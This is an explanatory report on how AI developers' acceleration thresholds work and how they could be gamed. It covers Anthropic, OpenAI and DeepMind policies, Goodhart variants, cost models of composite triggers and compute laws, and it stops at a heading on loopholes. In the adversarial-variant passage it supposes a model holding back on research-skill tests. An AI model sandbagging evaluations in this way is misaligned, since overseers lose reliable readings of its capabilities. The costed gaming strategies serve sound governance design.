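# Gaming AI acceleration thresholds: one bright line or several signals

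## What is an AI acceleration threshold, and why stay under it?

An AI acceleration threshold is a stated point at which an AI company commits to adding safeguards because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, have each published such thresholds in their policies for managing catastrophic risk. *AI research automation* means AI systems doing work that people used to do in developing new AI systems, such as writing code and running experiments. The companies worry that this could create a feedback loop in which each better model does more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner and staff have less time to check that each model is safe.

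The *acceleration factor* measures how fast the loop runs. It is the current speed of AI capability progress divided by its speed in a chosen baseline period. A developer that makes twelve months of baseline progress in six months has a factor of 2, and one that takes eight months has a factor of 1.5.

AI progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling its speed means squaring the yearly gain. The worked example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from a baseline year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power ("compute") and finds algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, the developer makes two such years of progress in one, for a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. Suppose that compute still only triples, because the supply of chips and data centres hasn't sped up. Algorithms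 then have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold in the year, which is three baseline years of algorithmic progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Better algorithms come from labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, which Cotra acknowledges is a simplifying assumption, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Finding better algorithms two to three times as fast then requires researchers who work four to nine times as fast. The same laboratory can then truthfully report a factor of 2, 3 or 9, depending on whether it means capabilities, algorithms or people, and a rule that does not specify which speed it means lets the developer choose.

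Developers can't measure the acceleration factor directly, so they estimate it from *signals*, which are any measured quantities they use to judge how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as scores on standard tests or the share of new code that AI writes. A *single threshold* trips when one signal passes one stated value, as in "add safeguards when the acceleration factor reaches 2". A *composite trigger* combines several signals, by an average, a count or a judgement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to watch how much code AI agents write on their own, whether the agents can finish tasks that take a human researcher weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. A composite trigger based on these signals could be "add safeguards when any two of them pass a set level".

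### The lines now in force

Anthropic last reworded its line on 8 July 2026. Either of two tests is enough to cross it. Under the replacement test, Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other test is "dramatic acceleration", and it has two conditions, both of which must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed significantly to the research.
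- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

So the headline is a single threshold at a factor of 2, with a good deal of judgement around it. The word "expects" means that a forecast can trip the line before any measurement does. "Plausibly" sets a low bar of proof on the cause, which makes it hard for the company to shelter behind uncertainty about why it has sped up. The double comparison pulls the other way, since progress must be twice as fast as the quicker of the two reference speeds. In the July revision Anthropic also settled a disputed case. If overall progress is constant or slowing, the line stays uncrossed even where progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic concedes in the same document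 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". (It has since stated in a stock-market filing that it is over the line, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.)

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself on crossing the threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, and systematic checks on whether Claude has picked up dangerous aims. It also plans to keep complete central logs of critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats and misbehaving insiders. Its recommendations for the industry go further. They say a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a state-backed thief nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this would take roughly Security Level 4 on the scale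 that the research organisation RAND devised for guarding model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic classes a model over the threshold as "highly capable" and takes on firmer duties for it. If the public version of its regular Risk Report on such a model leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the nearly unredacted text, and Anthropic will ask for public commentary within 30 days. Anthropic also commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all competitors at that capability level can make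 such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

Crossing a threshold used to have heavier consequences for Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Weaker consequences give a company less reason to stay under a threshold and provide less safety if it crosses.

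OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place. Critical means fully automated AI research, and either of two indicators is enough. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. In this report's terms, that pace is an acceleration factor of 5.

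At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As written, this is the most demanding threshold in the group. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it admits the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Its leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee may review that decision and the board may reverse it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI certifies itself in this category. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, its published report on the model, lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The critique also objects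 that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would end a halt. Without a definition, a halt could last very long, or OpenAI could define the safeguards hastily.

The only Critical finding so far is in cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same halt. OpenAI gave its Astra model that designation on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, and responded with stronger safeguards for the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so an overhead of that size directly slows research. On recursive self-improvement (RSI), OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", in a post that Business Today covered in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

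Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for AI acceleration. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML R&D is machine-learning research and development) when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates. It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company recommends security in line with RAND's Level 3 for acceleration and Level 4 for automation, and says the whole field would have to adopt Level 4 for it to do much good. Before external release or any risky internal use, the company's governance body must also accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. Further development doesn't require one.

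Google DeepMind sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a level. These may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so they come closer to a composite trigger than anything the other two companies use. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, faults the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

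Clymer and colleagues had proposed a pair of thresholds from outside the companies in April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. A laboratory reaches Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, a developer should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse its compute. Threshold Two is the point at which agents could quickly, for example within a year, become able to cause tens of millions of deaths. They would have to improve this much with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Before that point, developers should be rapidly disclosing new catastrophic risks to their home governments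 and should have security that can stop both spies and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They aren't binding, so there is no motive to game them, but crossing one also doesn't require anyone to act.

### Four ways to stay under

Suppose a developer's acceleration factor has reached 1.8 under a rule with a threshold of 2. The developer can build the safeguards and cross the threshold openly, as the rule provides. If it would rather not build them, it has four other options.

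*Real avoidance* is staying under a threshold by doing less of what the threshold is meant to limit. The developer might have only humans design experiments, cap the number of agents, or move compute from research to safety testing. Progress actually slows, so the reported 1.8 is accurate.

*Relocation* moves the activity to where the measure does not count it. A subsidiary or contractor could run the automated research, or the developer could concentrate its gains on abilities that its chosen tests leave out. *Mismeasurement* lowers the reported value without changing the activity. The developer could leave its strongest unreleased model out of the calculation, or credit the speed-up to hiring, which would make the condition about causes in Anthropic's wording appear unmet.

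*Redefinition* changes the wording, baseline or level of the threshold. If an index of capabilities rose 10 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and is now rising 24 points a year, the same scores show acceleration by a factor of 2.4 against 2024 but 1.6 against 2025. OpenAI prevents this change of baseline at its Critical level by fixing 2024 as the baseline. Anthropic excludes any period in which AI already contributed significantly, which shifts the argument to when AI's contribution became significant.

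Some redefinition is honest repair. Anthropic justified its July change by arguing that if other factors keep offsetting the push from AI, the trend should continue, and that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is a fair argument, but the change also narrowed the set of cases that count as a crossing while the company was speeding up. Anthropic's board approves such changes and the company publishes a log of them, so outsiders can at least argue about the reasons. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its writer's personal views on the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic had the power to make revisions from the start. From here on, *gaming* means relocation, mismeasurement, and redefinition that serves the developer's own interest. It does not include real avoidance.

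The distinction matters because of what the thresholds are for. OpenAI justifies its Critical level by the fear that new capabilities and risks will emerge faster than its oversight can identify and mitigate them. A developer that really slows down reduces that danger and gives its staff more time for each model. If the acceleration is only relocated or mismeasured, the loop runs as fast as before, but everyone who relies on the reported figure believes the extra safeguards are unnecessary, which is arguably worse than having no figure.

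Even when a developer really does stay under a threshold, the benefit is limited. These thresholds mostly measure speed, so a developer that holds its acceleration factor at 1.9 for two years still makes 3.8 baseline years of progress without being required to add any safeguards. One company's restraint also doesn't bind the others. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

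## What does it cost to game one number or several?

A developer that wants to report an acceleration factor of 1.9 when the true figure is 2.1 has to hide work, drop awkward tests or argue for a more favourable baseline. This takes money and staff time, and somebody might find out. If all that is a greater burden than the safeguards would be, the developer may as well cross the threshold openly. The strength of a rule therefore depends partly on how hard it is to game. Economists have studied this difficulty for decades in other settings, such as monetary policy, teachers' pay and income tax.

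### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or penalized based on it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had recently begun to set money supply targets to control inflation, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart commented that a statistical pattern tends to break down once it is used for control. In an account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The better-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When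 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The popular wording of Goodhart's law leaves out his point that authorities like to show they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. An AI company that writes its own threshold, measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed is both the authority and the party under pressure.

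*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law groups together. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and accepts cases that score well on the proxy. For AI acceleration, the goal is to keep the true speed-up within safe bounds, and the proxy is the reported factor or signal.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who selects on the proxy also selects on the error. Suppose a developer's true factor is 2.1, and it has five equally defensible ways to estimate it, each with a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 1.87 on average. If the developer reports that one, its answer will be wrong even though every step of the calculation is sound. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this. *Embedded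 Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, nonetheless rates it the easiest variant to overcome, because someone who knows the size of the error can correct for it with Bayes' rule. An auditor who knew that the developer had picked the lowest of five would add back about 0.23.

That correction works less well when very large errors sometimes occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow the normal distribution, which makes very large errors rare. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the effect can become strong. Among the cases with the best proxy scores, a better score then goes with a worse result on the goal. A faulty grader that marks a strong model's correct answers wrong could produce errors of this kind, and a developer looking for its lowest readings would find them.

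The *extremal* variant arises when a relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share of a company's code that AI writes may track the speed of research quite well, but the share can't pass 100 per cent however fast research goes. If the company extrapolated its early data and set the threshold at a value corresponding to 120 per cent, the threshold would never trip. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolating and the extremal variant to extrapolating, and describes the extremal kind as harder to see coming because the change is sharp.

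The *causal* variant comes from the regulator's own intervention. Better models raise both the share of code that AI writes and the speed of research, so a company's safety board might see the two rise together and order engineers to write more code by hand. The share would fall, but if AI agents still designed the experiments and ran them overnight, research would hardly slow, though the board might sincerely believe otherwise.

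In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. A research division that will lose compute to new safeguards might run its strongest agents on a project that the calculation leaves out. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more it attracts corruption. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An acceleration rule that subtracts progress due to extra staff could have a cobra effect if a company hired people it hardly needed and credited them with the speed-up. The AI could also be the adversary. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* points to evidence that frontier models can become aware that they are being tested, and argues that they can adapt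 to test conditions without instruction. A model that held back on tests of research skill would lower the reading without the company's knowledge.

Only the adversarial variant of the four necessarily involves gaming. The others can mislead a developer that is trying to be accurate, so a suspiciously low reading doesn't prove bad faith. Fines for false reporting therefore wouldn't get rid of all the errors.

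### What a measure does to the work it leaves out

Even an accurate measure can do harm when pay depends on it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays someone to do a job with several parts but can measure only some of them. The paper begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests, and said that a flat salary would be better.

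Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right, using the example of a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can see whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worthless. The contractor will happily work some hours without a bonus, say ten a week, and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed fee he does as the homeowner wishes and spends five hours on speed and five on detail. With a bonus for punctuality, each hour on detail costs him bonus money, so he spends all his time on speed. As an invented example, suppose the job's value is the square root of speed hours times detail hours. The value falls from √(5 × 5) = 5 to √(10 × 0) = 0, and it stays at 0 even if the bonus induces him to work twelve hours. A penalty for punctuality would do no better than the fixed fee, since he would then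 neglect the schedule, so the best contract contains no incentive.

More generally, they find that the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the competing activities become harder to measure. A threshold on a single signal creates the same problem, because it gives managers a reason to hold down whatever the signal counts and no reason to restrain anything else. If the signal is the share of code that AI writes, managers can relocate AI's work without falsifying any figures, by having people go back to writing code while AI agents choose the experiments and interpret the results.

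This result holds only when the two kinds of work compete for the same attention. If they help each other, rewarding the measured one also encourages the other. For example, tight limits on what AI agents may do unsupervised would lower a signal of agent autonomy and make the agents safer. The case for a fixed wage also assumes that the contractor does some good work without incentive pay. Removing a threshold would not improve the safety of a developer that takes no precautions without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who can manipulate the measure itself. If manipulation wastes resources, the employer should set the incentive at the strength that best balances this waste against the honest work the incentive encourages.

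### A worked example with three signals

If one signal leaves too much out, the natural remedy is to add more. Whether this makes the threshold harder to game depends on how the rule combines the signals, and a small invented example shows how much.

Suppose a developer has three signals, A, B and C, on a common scale. A might be progress on tests that an outside body runs, B the length of the tasks that the company's agents can finish alone, and C a staff survey about how much AI helps. Each is 1 unit above its limit. Lowering a signal by g units through gaming costs 5g² for A, 2g² for B and 0.25g² for C, since the outside tests are the hardest to influence and the survey is the easiest. g is squared because a developer uses its easiest tricks first, so lowering a signal twice as far costs four times as much.

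Under a *single threshold*, the developer lowers one signal by 1 unit. This costs 5 × 1² = 5 if the rule uses A, 2 if it uses B and 0.25 if it uses C.

Now let the rule trip when the *equal-weight average* is over the limit. The average is 1 unit too high, so the three reductions, a, b and c, have to add up to 3. The developer doesn't care which signals supply them. It keeps cutting wherever the next small cut is cheapest, and it has found the best mix when the next cut costs the same everywhere. The cost of a further small cut is 10a per unit for A, 4b for B and 0.5c for C (the derivatives of 5a², 2b² and 0.25c²). Setting all three equal to a common value λ gives:

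- a = λ/10, b = λ/4 and c = 2λ
- a + b + c = 2.35λ = 3, so λ ≈ 1.277
- a ≈ 0.13, b ≈ 0.32 and c ≈ 2.55
- total cost = 5 × 0.13² + 2 × 0.32² + 0.25 × 2.55² ≈ 0.08 + 0.20 + 1.63 ≈ 1.91

The developer gets 85 per cent of the reduction from the staff survey. A and B still read well above their limits, by 0.87 and 0.68, but C now reads 1.55 below its limit and cancels them out.

If the rule trips on *any one* signal, the developer has to lower all three by 1 unit, at a cost of 5 + 2 + 0.25 = 7.25. If it trips on *any two*, the developer can leave A over its limit and lower only B and C, for 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. If it trips only when *all three* are over, lowering C is enough, for 0.25. If the rule uses the average but counts any signal below its limit as exactly at the limit, C can no longer make up for A and B. The average then reaches the limit only when every signal does, so the cost is again 7.25.

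| Rule | Cheapest way to stay under | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold on A | Lower A by 1 | 5 |
| Single threshold on B | Lower B by 1 | 2 |
| Single threshold on C | Lower C by 1 | 0.25 |
| Equal-weight average | Lower A by 0.13, B by 0.32, C by 2.55 | 1.91 |
| Average, with no credit below a signal's own limit | Lower all three by 1 | 7.25 |
| Trips on any one signal | Lower all three by 1 | 7.25 |
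| Trips on any two signals | Lower B and C by 1 | 2.25 |
| Trips only on all three | Lower C by 1 | 0.25 |

Several signals can thus be much harder to game than one, or no harder at all. A single threshold on A costs more than twice as much to beat as a threshold on the average of A, B and C. The average is weak because the survey, C, is easy to move. If the rule-maker drops it and averages only A and B, the cost rises from 1.91 to 4 ÷ (1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 5.71. If instead all three signals had cost 2g², the average would have cost 6, as much as the any-one rule and three times as much as a single threshold. Averaging is a poor rule when the developer can move some signals much more easily than others, which is surely the case for real signals of acceleration.

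*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public registry in which AI agents earn reputation scores from plain averages of users' ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would take its score to 0. A cap on each rating stops that attack, but a handful of maximum ratings can still lift most agents past a high bar. A mild cap also helps only a little in the three-signal example. If C can count for at most 1 unit below its limit, the developer lowers C by 2 and gets the remaining 1 unit from A and B, which raises the cost only from 1.91 to about 2.43.

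A stricter design makes one or more signals critical. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that grades AI agents' work with a weighted average but caps the result at the lowest score among the critical components, so good marks on minor matters can't hide a serious failure. For acceleration, the combined reading would be the average or signal A, whichever is higher. The developer would have to lower A by a full unit, at a cost of 5, and then lower B and C by the other 2 units between them, at a cost of 0.89, for a total of 5.89.

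The rule-maker can also change the weights. If each weight is proportional to the cost of gaming that signal, A gets 69 per cent, B 28 per cent and C 3 per cent. C is still easy to push down, but doing so now barely moves the average. The lowest-cost response is then to lower all three by exactly 1 unit, which brings the cost back to 7.25. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a decision-maker wants a score to be as accurate as possible but the person it describes can distort the inputs. The best score gives some inputs less weight than their information alone would justify, to discourage distortion, and gives others more so that the score is right on average. Ball finds that the decision-maker does better with only this score than with all the underlying data, because he would be tempted to use the data differently once he had them.

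The trouble is that a developer knows its own gaming costs and an outsider has to guess them, and in Ball's model, too, the costs are private. Suppose the outside tests turn out to be as soft as the survey, so that A also costs only 0.25g². The weighted average that looked so strong now costs about 0.51 to beat, since 69 per cent of it rests on a signal that the developer can move almost for free. The equal-weight average costs 1.06 and the any-one rule 2.5. So the any-one rule is the safer choice for a rule-maker who doesn't know which signals are soft. (Hiding the weights is another possible defence.)

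### When the signals are linked

The example assumes that the developer has to lower each signal separately, but often it won't have to. A company that files its strongest unreleased model under a separate project could keep that model out of the outside tests, the agent trials and the staff survey in one move. Suppose such a move lowers all three signals by g units at a cost of 3g². Under the any-one rule, the developer would use it to lower the signals by about 0.71 units and then lower each one separately by the remaining 0.29, for a total cost of 3 × 0.71² + 7.25 × 0.29² ≈ 2.12. With the same move available, gaming a single threshold on A costs about 1.88. Because all three signals depend on the same hidden fact, B and C now add less than 0.25 to the cost of gaming, compared with 2.25 when the developer had to lower each signal separately.

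A developer can also lower every signal by actually slowing down, which the rule-maker has no objection to. If a real slowdown costs 4g² and the developer can combine it with gaming, it divides the reduction between the two in inverse proportion to their costs. Under a single threshold on C, 6 per cent of the reduction in the reading comes from a real slowdown, compared with 32 per cent under the equal-weight average and 64 per cent under the any-one rule. A rule that costs more to game therefore produces more real restraint, even if it doesn't stop gaming altogether.

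Gaming one signal can also set off another, which helps the rule-maker. If a company credits human engineers with code that AI wrote, the AI share falls, but output per engineer rises and may trigger its own signal. Suppose that every unit the developer takes off C adds 0.2 to A. Under the any-one rule, the developer then has to lower A by 1.2 units to offset the rise, and its total cost goes from 7.25 to 7.2 + 2 + 0.25 = 9.45. For AI oversight in general, Issues in Science and Technology similarly favours several measures that constrain one another, each covering one aspect of a system, over a single score that hides the trade-offs between them.

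Signals constrain one another only if the developer has to satisfy them at the same time. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) analyses an applicant who can alter her features to pass a series of tests. In one example she starts at (0, 0), and her effort is the distance she moves. One test requires 4y − 3x to be at least 1, and the other requires x to be at least 1. To pass both at once she has to reach (1, 1), a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41. If she takes the tests in turn, she can move up to (0, ¼) to pass the first, then across to (1, ¼) to pass the second, for a total of 1.25. She would now fail the first test, but nobody checks it again. The paper proves that testing in sequence never requires more effort from the applicant than testing all at once, and that the saving can be arbitrarily large when the angle between the two boundaries is small. A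 developer whose outside tests fall in March and whose code records go to auditors in June could save effort in the same way, by lowering A in March and changing C only after the March reading was recorded, which would remove the extra 2.2 that the opposing signals had added.

### False alarms

Random error also causes more false alarms under the any-one rule than under a single threshold. Suppose a developer is safely below the line, but chance pushes each signal over its limit in 5 per cent of periods, independently of the others. A single threshold then gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. A rule that trips on any one of three signals does so in 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent, one that needs at least two in about 0.7 per cent, and one that needs all three in about 0.01 per cent.

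Few developers would accept needless safeguards in one period out of seven, so the rule-maker would have to raise the limits, and every rise means the developer has to reduce its signals by less. How much this matters depends on how large the random errors are compared with the gap the developer wants to close. Suppose there are three signals with independent, normally distributed errors, and the limits are set so that each rule gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The developer starts 1 unit above the limit that a single threshold would have. If the standard error is a tenth of a unit, the any-one rule costs about 6.6 to game and the equal-weight average 2.2, much as before. If it is a whole unit, the any-one rule costs 2.0 and a rule that trips on any two signals about 5.4. The average then costs 5.5, because errors partly cancel in an average and the rule-maker can set a tighter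 limit. The any-one rule and the average cost the same at a standard error of about 0.58 units.

So the choice between the any-one rule and the average is an empirical question. The any-one rule is better when the figures are exact and the gap is large, while averaging or requiring two signals is better when the figures are rough and the gap is small. If the errors aren't independent, say because all three signals rely on the same faulty test questions, the any-one rule adds fewer false alarms and averaging cancels less of the error.

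### Why readings pile up just below a line

All these rules have a cut-off, so a developer will game a signal to close a small gap but not a large one. Suppose crossing the cut-off brings a penalty F, the full cost of the safeguards, and closing a gap of g units between the reading and the cut-off costs kg². The developer closes the gap when kg² is smaller than F, or equivalently when g is smaller than √(F/k). With F = 4, it closes any gap below √(4/5) ≈ 0.89 units on signal A, where k = 5, and any gap below 4 units on the soft signal C, where k = 0.25.

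Very small gaps are always worth closing under these assumptions. When the gap shrinks to a tenth, the cost of closing it shrinks to a hundredth, but the penalty for leaving it open stays the same. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the effect in controlled trials of a system that selects the AI agents with the highest reports. When only selection mattered, every agent whose honest report fell just short of the cut-off, and that could cross it by exaggerating, did so. A penalty that grew roughly with the square of the misreport cut the rate to 28 per cent but couldn't bring it to zero, because the benefit of selection arrives all at once at the cut-off. The rate fell to zero only under a mechanism that also compensated correctly for that benefit.

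If many developers face the same line, the result is *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. Developers with gaps smaller than √(F/k) move to the line, and those with larger gaps stay where they are and bear F. A chart of reported values would then show a spike at the limit, an empty stretch above it and normal numbers beyond. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found such spikes and holes in Pakistani tax records at "notches", points where the whole tax bill jumps. Suppose the tax rate is 10 per cent on incomes up to 100,000, and 15 per cent on the whole of any higher income. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000, and would have to earn about 105,900 to keep as much above the cut-off. Anyone earning an amount in between would have more money and more free time if they cut their earnings to 100,000.

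People with higher incomes could reasonably stay above the line, but some of them also cut back to it. The lecture notes *PhD course bunching* use the term "marginal buncher" for the person who is indifferent between the two. In the acceleration example, this is the developer whose gap is exactly √(F/k).

Real data are messier than this. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version of the Pakistani study, estimates how many taxpayers can't or don't adjust from the number who remain in the range where nobody should want to be. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, model how such obstacles spread the spike around the line. An AI developer that can't predict its next test score exactly would have good reason to aim for 1.8 or 1.9 under a threshold of 2, and an investigator who looked only at values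 between 1.95 and 2 would miss that developer. With only a handful of frontier companies, there may be no spike at all, and the evidence would have to come from one company's readings over time.

Gaming may also have a fixed cost, f. Setting up a subsidiary costs something however little work goes into it, and even a small lie carries some chance of exposure. The developer then closes only gaps smaller than √((F − f)/k), and closes none if f is larger than F. This fixed cost is the main reason a small gap may not be worth closing, and it is why the odds of detection matter even for tiny adjustments.

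For a composite trigger, the same formula applies with the cost of the whole package in place of k. If all three signals are equally far above their limits and F is 4, the developer closes gaps of up to 0.74 units under the any-one rule and up to 1.45 under the equal-weight average. Gaming the any-one rule leaves three signals just below their limits in the same period, which an attentive outsider might find odd. Gaming the average doesn't require any signal to be near its limit, and the clue is a soft signal that has dropped far below the others.

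A heavier penalty makes more of the low readings false, because a fourfold rise in F doubles the range of gaps worth closing. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this as a general trade-off in which data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly.

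## How have developers and chip makers responded to compute limits?

AI acceleration thresholds are too new to have much of a record, but governments have limited computing power since 2022, long enough for companies to respond. There are two kinds of limit. The EU and California place duties on developers that train an AI model with more than a set amount of compute, and New York will do so from January 2027. The United States restricts exports to China of chips that exceed set performance levels.

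### Why laws count training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model consists of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, and training adjusts them as the model processes data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

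Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A developer would need about 5,300 of these chips running at full speed to reach 10²⁵ operations in ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

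Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure for deciding which models regulators should look at. Researchers have found scaling laws that link more training compute to better performance, and a more capable model can do more damage. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts. A company that rents out the chips could check the figure without learning any trade secrets. Very large training runs are also expensive, so a high limit spares small companies.

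Heim and Koessler also consider training compute hard to game. If the model's design and training method stay the same, a developer that uses less compute to stay under a limit does end up with a less capable model. All the loopholes that lawyers worry about come from changing the method. Heim and Koessler count gradual efficiency gains as ordinary progress, but they accept that these gains weaken the link between a fixed limit and the risk. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter and decide on safeguards after testing the model.

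### The limits in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can contest the presumption by trying to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

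A lower figure of 10²³ indicates that a model is "general-purpose" and brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefer it for now because a single number reflects both the size of the model and the quantity of data. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many other duties, but these rules stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

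The EU adds up the compute a developer uses for the large first training run ("pre-training"), for any later training that improves the model before release, and for generating artificial training data.

California's limit is 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with rewards. A developer must publish a short report whenever it releases a model over the limit. If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send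 the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a rich company can't escape it by training the model in a small subsidiary.

New York has the same limit, and the New York State Senate (2026) adopted California's counting rule almost word for word. The state's first version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), required a model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs at published cloud prices. Because chips get cheaper every year, a model covered at 2025 prices could have been exempt at 2027 prices with the same number of operations. The state dropped the cost condition in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

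### Loopholes in the count

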